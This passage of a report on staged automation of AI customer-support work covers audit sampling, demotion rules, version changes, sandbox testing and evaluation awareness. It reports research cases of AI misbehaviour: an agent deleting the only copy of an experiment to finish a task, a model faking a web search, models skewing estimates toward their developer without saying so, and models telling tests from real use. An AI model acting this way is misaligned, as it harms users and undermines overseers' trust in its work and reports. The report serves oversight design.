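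Keeta divides confirmed failures by all conversations, including those nobody inspected. Jiang and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on the failure rate. For example, if a desk inspects 500 of 10,000 conversations and confirms 100 failures, the figure is 1%. If the other 9,500 contain another 200, the true rate is 3%. Better screening would also raise the figure, even if the service did not change.

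*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people understand AI-produced research, recommends choosing some audits at random so that trends are meaningful. It calculates that a 99% chance of finding at least one failure requires 17 audits if a quarter of the items fail, and 459 if 1% fail. A desk should therefore keep its random sample intact and add any targeted inspections on top of it.

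### Rules for switching off

T-Tech gives each topic its own pair of models and monitors each topic separately. Borovkov and colleagues report that the company tracks the estimated share of critical actions that operators would accept, how often operators reject the final action or repair earlier ones, how often customers return, and customer satisfaction. When any of these crosses its limit, the software automatically returns that topic to draft mode, where operators' new corrections serve as training data. T-Tech retrains both models on recent cases, sets a new confidence threshold, and repeats the topic's calibration before restoring automation. Topics with too few examples stay in draft mode.

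Separate error limits for each topic matter because a small topic's error rate can rise sharply with little effect on the overall rate. Suppose 400 of a desk's 10,000 monthly cases concern lost parcels, and their error rate jumps from 1% to 15% while the rate for other cases stays at 1%. The overall rate rises only to 1.56%. A 500-case audit would contain about 20 lost-parcel cases, about three of them with errors, and an alarm set at ten errors across the whole audit would probably not go off. The desk can audit a larger share of small, risky topics, then weight the results when it calculates the overall rate.

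T-Tech's limits also share a weakness with the acceptance rate. Operators can reject a final action or repair an earlier one only in sessions they see, so as automation spreads, those two measures cover a smaller and more difficult share of the work. Customer satisfaction and returns have the blind spots already described. The daily quality scores from T-Tech's trained evaluators could fill the gap, but Borovkov and colleagues do not list them among the triggers.

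The promotion rule in The Digital Apprentice could hold back a good system, but its demotion rule is better. Weber and Taneja let the system lower a skill's level automatically when the correction rate exceeds a limit or the inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain the level, the skill must pass the promotion test and be authorised by a person again. But at the highest level people step in only for exceptions, so corrections become rare even if errors do not. If the error rate rises to 6% and people notice one error in ten, the correction rate is 0.6%, and a 5% limit would not trigger a demotion. The rule would work if the desk calculated the correction rate only from its random audit sample.

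*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a third design. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, and the score determines which of four permission levels the agent holds. The top level starts at 91, but an agent enters it only after staying above 96 for the whole 50-action window. It leaves that level as soon as its score falls to 91. The five-point gap prevents an agent near the boundary from switching back and forth. A low safety score or a detected attempt to hijack the agent also demotes it immediately, and software outside the agent enforces the tighter permissions. When safety falls below its minimum, the framework also restores the last stable version.

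Like an audit of 50 cases, the window of 50 actions can show that an agent is performing very badly, but it can't distinguish a 1% error rate from a 3% one. The score also has no minimum for accuracy, which counts for 25% of the total. An agent that scores 75 on accuracy and 98 on everything else gets 92.25 overall, which is enough to keep full autonomy. A desk that copies the design should set a separate limit for material errors, as AWS does for safety.

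AWS also places test cases with known answers in live traffic and checks whether the agent uses the right tools in the right order. This needs no reviewer, so it suits an automated category well. A desk could have a test customer ask about a parcel every hour and check that the system looks up the right order. Such tests detect only the failures that somebody thought to test for.

Claude Code's rule is much simpler. According to Anthropic, the automated check that now replaces most permission requests returns the user to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment, so returning to manual approval is not necessarily safe. Nor is returning to draft mode. If a category's error rate rises to 3% and reviewers catch 13.6% of the errors, about 2.6% of the replies customers receive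 will still contain an error, well above a 1% limit. When the drafts are known to be bad, staff should write the replies themselves, and the desk can hide the drafts or keep them for comparison.

The desk should also find the cause of a failure before anyone retrains the model. Jiang and colleagues sort confirmed failures into model errors, faults in the written policy or prompt, broken tools, inspector mistakes, and technical breakdowns. Where possible, they rerun the case, changing one possible cause at a time. If a help article gives the wrong deadline, the remedy is to correct the article, since retraining would only teach the model to work around the error.

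Retraining may also fail to fix the problem. When T-Tech added 40,000 operator corrections to 170,000 ordinary examples, the model's agreement with operators on previously rejected cases rose from 14.88% to 25.72%. It still differed from the operator in about three quarters of those cases, though some were matters of taste. At Keeta, one common training method taught the model to hand customers to staff immediately, and the model passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. A repaired system therefore needs new evidence that it performs well before it works alone again.

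### Changes that reopen the decision

A desk can switch off an automated category before any alarm is raised. The decision to automate it was based on evidence about a particular system doing a particular mix of work, and some changes to either make that evidence out of date immediately.

| Change | Example | What to do before automation continues |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider replaces the model | Run the new version silently beside the old one |
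| Prompt or tool | Engineers shorten the instructions | Rerun fixed tests, then compare live answers |
| Policy | The returns period falls from 30 days to 14 | Update the sources and return affected cases to draft mode |
| Product | The shop starts selling subscriptions | Send those questions to staff until the category passes with them |
| Customer group | The company opens in another country | Test the new group separately |

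Policy changes are easy to overlook because nobody has changed the AI system. Jiang and colleagues note that behaviour that was correct can become wrong when the rules change, and Keeta judges each old case by the policy in force at the time. The desk's auditors also need to know which policy was in force when each reply was sent. Otherwise they will mark last month's correct 30-day replies as errors, or approve this month's incorrect ones.

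Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that providers can also release new versions faster than an organisation can test them. AWS's design reruns a set of tests after every change to the prompt, configuration or tools, and blocks the release if a test attack leads to even one unauthorised use of a tool. At Keeta, a new version of the in-house model must first score at least as well as the current version in simulation. Keeta then compares it on live traffic with the outside company's model that the in-house one is meant to replace, and a person approves the release.

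Comparing model versions on the same cases saves a lot of checking. Suppose the old and new models answer the same 2,000 tickets and give materially different answers to 120. Only those 120 can make their error rates differ. If a checker finds that the old model was wrong in 10 of them and the new one in 25, the new model's error rate is 0.75 percentage points higher. A category with a 0.5% error rate would rise to 1.25%, above a 1% limit. The desk should still check some of the matching answers, because both models may rely on the same wrong help article.

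Small corrections need less testing. If an engineer corrects a spelling mistake in the greeting, the fixed tests are probably enough. The desk should decide in advance which changes count as small, since the engineer who made a change is poorly placed to judge.

### Keeping staff able to take the work back

The desk needs people who can take a category back from the AI, even long after the rollout ends. Handling 10,000 cases a month by hand would take 500 hours, or about three full-time jobs. The company can assign enough trained staff to other work that can wait, or arrange cover from another team.

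Keeping staff skilled is harder than keeping enough capacity. Staff who no longer answer order-status questions will forget the courier's unusual codes, and new recruits will never learn them. The desk can prevent this by giving staff a random 2% of cases to answer without a draft, which is 200 cases, or ten hours' work, a month. It can also use these replies to measure the current human error rate and compare it with the system's.

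Returning a case to staff can change how they judge it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic, 2025) studied clinicians using an AI system that withheld its less reliable predictions and told them when it did. Hiding bad predictions partly protected the clinicians' accuracy. But when they knew the AI had abstained, they missed more conditions that needed treatment, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. The desk therefore can't assume that staff will handle returned cases as well as they did before automation.

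The desk can measure this with a quarterly drill that returns the whole category to staff for a day, about 500 cases and 25 hours of work at this volume. It records how long customers wait and blind-checks a sample of the replies. If the queue grows out of control, the desk needs either more backup staff or a plan to tell customers that answers will take longer. Otherwise, staff may clear the backlog by approving drafts they haven't read.

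## What a staged rollout cannot show

A desk can follow every step described so far and still know little about some of the ways automation goes wrong, partly because a reviewer who corrects one step in a case also changes the rest of it.

### What would have followed a rejected step

When an operator rejects a proposed step, the rejection interrupts the system's chain of actions, so the developers never see how it would have continued. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a subscription and the system proposes opening the wrong account. The operator rejects the step and opens the right one, and nobody learns whether the system would have noticed the wrong name on the next screen or cancelled a stranger's subscription. Borovkov and colleagues report this problem in T-Tech's logs. They add that operators can judge whole sequences more reliably than single steps, because whether a step is acceptable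 can depend on what the system does next.

The gap hardly matters when a ticket needs a single reply, but it matters a lot in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the system has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it completes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of tasks without an error. Reviewers would make one correction per task on average and might consider the system nearly ready. Without reviewers, about 64% of tasks would contain at least one error.

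Real errors tend to cluster. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting model rather than an established law. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators marked the first mistake. In those runs, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. One reason may be that a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning.

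Suppose the system gets a step wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Over 20 steps it still gets about 95% of steps right, but it now completes 54% of tasks without an error, because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks. When reviewers correct a step, the error rate on the next step returns to 3%. If they catch every error, the log contains an average of 0.6 errors per task. Without review, the system would make an average of 0.92, about 50% more.

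The log therefore shows fairly well how often a task first goes wrong, since nobody has intervened before that point, but it is a poor guide to how badly the task would end. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, agents that made a mistake still completed the task 30.5% of the time. At that recovery rate, the system in the first example would complete about 55% of tasks, including those where it recovered from a mistake. But recovery depends on the work. Coding agents often recovered because their environment gave them detailed feedback, whereas a support system gets no error message when it quotes the wrong refund. Agents operating a computer tended to notice an error but stay stuck.

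### Running complete tasks in a sandbox

The desk can observe the missing steps by letting the system finish whole tasks in a sandbox, a copy of the support software with invented customers. With 200 tasks, the desk can estimate the completion rate to within about seven percentage points.

Checkers should examine every action as well as the result. One agent in Rahman and colleagues' data ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find and finished its task. The test scored the run as solved, although the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A support system could similarly refund the wrong customer, then refund the right one and close the ticket.

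A sandbox can also mislead if it differs from the live system. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tests a new model on real conversations before release. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, let the new model write the next reply, and count how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occur. For GPT-5.4 they predicted that 1.7 replies in 100,000 would involve "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test and live environments, and less from changes in what users asked.

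Tool responses are particularly hard to simulate because they depend on records that keep changing. OpenAI's researchers had a second model simulate these responses in coding sessions by the company's staff. A third model was then shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to live services. A support desk could similarly give a simulator old tickets, dated help articles and read-only order records.

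Having fewer steps between checks also helps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks a task into the smallest possible pieces and deals with errors at each one. A refund dispute won't divide so neatly, but software can at least confirm that the name on the account matches the ticket before the system changes anything. Without such checks, the small initial release is the desk's first chance to see how the system finishes real cases alone, which is another reason to check every case in it.

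### When customers learn that nobody is checking

In draft mode, customers deal with staff, and some will behave differently once they know that software is answering. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent*, reports a survey of 1,001 US adults in which more than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot, and more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away. Parloa, which commissioned the survey, sells AI agents for customer service, and people may not do what they tell a pollster. But if worse service drives away impatient customers with awkward questions, the remaining cases will be easier and the category's figures may improve.

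Dishonest customers could adapt too. Suppose a desk receives 1,000 small refund claims a week, 1% of them are false, and the system wrongly pays 80% of the false ones. It makes eight bad payments, an error rate of 0.8%. If word spreads that nobody reads these claims and the false share rises to 5%, the system makes 40 bad payments and the error rate reaches 4%, even though the system judges each claim as well as before.

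A trial as short as T-Tech's will probably miss such changes, because customers need time to learn. A control group may not reveal them either, since customers in both groups hear the same rumours. The desk can instead track claims per 1,000 orders and compare the rate with the level before automation. It can also limit the total value of refunds the system pays each week without review, and keep sending a random share of claims to staff.

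Auditors also need to check the customer's claim against the courier's record, because a refund for a parcel falsely reported missing may still follow the policy.

### Harm that appears late or somewhere else

A support system might tell a small business owner that an old invoice is no longer needed. The owner discovers the mistake a year later, when the tax office asks for the invoice, and may not remember where the advice came from. A patient whose clinic wrongly dismisses a symptom may end up at a different hospital, and the clinic may never learn of the mistake.

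Blind checks can find such errors before the harm appears, but only if the checker can recognise them at the time. For slower effects, the desk can use a comparison group it already has, since staff answer a random 2% of cases without a draft to keep their skills up. At 10,000 cases a month, that is 2,400 cases a year to compare with the automated ones. Suppose 2% of customers whom staff answered later cancel their accounts, against 3% of those whom the system answered. The difference would be clear after a year but not after a month, because 200 human-handled cases would include only about four cancellations.

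This comparison misses harm that does not appear in the organisation's records. A clinic could look for such harm by asking a random sample of patients six months later whether they sought treatment elsewhere. Continued review is the safer choice for categories where an error that surfaces late could be serious and nobody can arrange follow-up.

A reviewer who reads one reply at a time will miss some errors. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was OpenAI. Their replies often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no bias on this question. Each estimate might look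 reasonable by itself, so a reviewer can detect the bias only by comparing answers to questions that differ in a single detail.

Betley and colleagues designed the tasks for their study, and many of the biases were small. But a desk can easily use the same method: run 200 old tickets twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as whether the customer mentions a competitor, and check whether the advice changes. A desk that uses an AI model to grade drafts should also hide which system wrote them. In another test from the study, coding agents scored answers higher when a label attributed them to a more capable model, although the same model had written them all.

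### Whether the model behaves differently in a trial

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A system with this ability might perform well in shadow mode partly because it detects that it is in a trial or that its output has no effect.

Researchers usually measure a model's ability to recognize tests by showing it transcripts and asking which ones come from tests. In a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues with 1,000 transcripts, the best AUROC (also called AUC, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Because the researchers asked the question directly, these scores do not establish that a model would identify tests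 unprompted, or act differently if it did.

The link between models' awareness of being tested and their behaviour looks weak and does not always run in the expected direction. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 models with publicly available weights. One flatly refused 16.5% of requests presented as real and 10.7% of the same requests presented as hypothetical. In a separate test of 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18% to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and to 13.2% when it included a warning that a grader would assess the answer.

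Williams and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for ordinary drafting. They had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, and it labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, along with 5.12% of replayed conversations and 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests. The model relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A shadow run uses real customers' messages, so it should look much more like the real and replayed conversations than like a conventional test.

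A model's written reasoning does not show everything the model has recognised. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, Anthropic's researchers looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by translating the model's internal activity into text. They found it at rates above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% in ordinary use. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being evaluated.

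A model told that it is live may still suspect a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were in an evaluation. Text in the style of AI researchers raised that figure by 13 to 27 percentage points. A desk should therefore base its test messages on customers' own wording. It should also use the same prompt and tools in shadow mode as it will use live, and have the blocked send function return the usual confirmation. If the desk tells the model in shadow mode that a person will check every draft, the model may reasonably leave details for that person to fill in, and the desk will then automate a system with different instructions from the one it tested.

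The desk can also compare the error rate from its blind checks with the rate in the first weeks of automation, when someone checks every reply. A large rise would show that something had changed, whatever the cause. For a system that answers questions about parcels, errors that reviewers miss are a much more likely danger than a model that behaves well only under test. Such behaviour is a greater concern in an agent that can move money or change many accounts, because the desk must rely more on sandbox tests, which are easier for a model to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments to reduce this problem.

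### Pressure to automate early

Draft mode may save little time, so a company that has promised savings has to automate to deliver them. Those savings have come more slowly than many expected. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders in which only 21% had cut staff because of AI. Among those that had, the average cut was 16.7% of the workforce. A manager whose budget already assumes fewer staff has a reason to approve a system too soon, though the survey does not establish that managers do so.

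When a backlog builds up, hurried reviewers change fewer drafts, so the case for removing review looks stronger just when a manager is short of reviewers. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a material error. If reviewers go from catching 80% of the errors to 20%, and from rewording 5% of the sound drafts to 1%, the share of drafts accepted unchanged rises from 91% to 98%, even though the drafts are no better.

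Companies sometimes reverse automation, though not necessarily because they hurried. Illingworth (2026) recounts in *The Work AI Handed Back* that Ford put 350 experienced engineers back on vehicle quality in June 2026 after automated checks disappointed the company. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly believed that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. That was a mistake about what the technology could do, and his explanation does not mention a savings target.

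The best protection is for the manager to set aside time for checking before the run starts, so that a busy week does not use it up. The plan that allows four errors in 913 blind checks takes about 46 hours at three minutes each, much less time than reviewing every draft. The manager can also wait to record savings until the category has run at full volume within its error limit. It helps, too, if nobody has promised job cuts by a certain date. Borovkov and colleagues describe T-Tech's system as a way to serve a growing number of customers, not to reduce staff. With that aim, another two months of review for a category delays some growth in capacity but does not leave the desk without reviewers.
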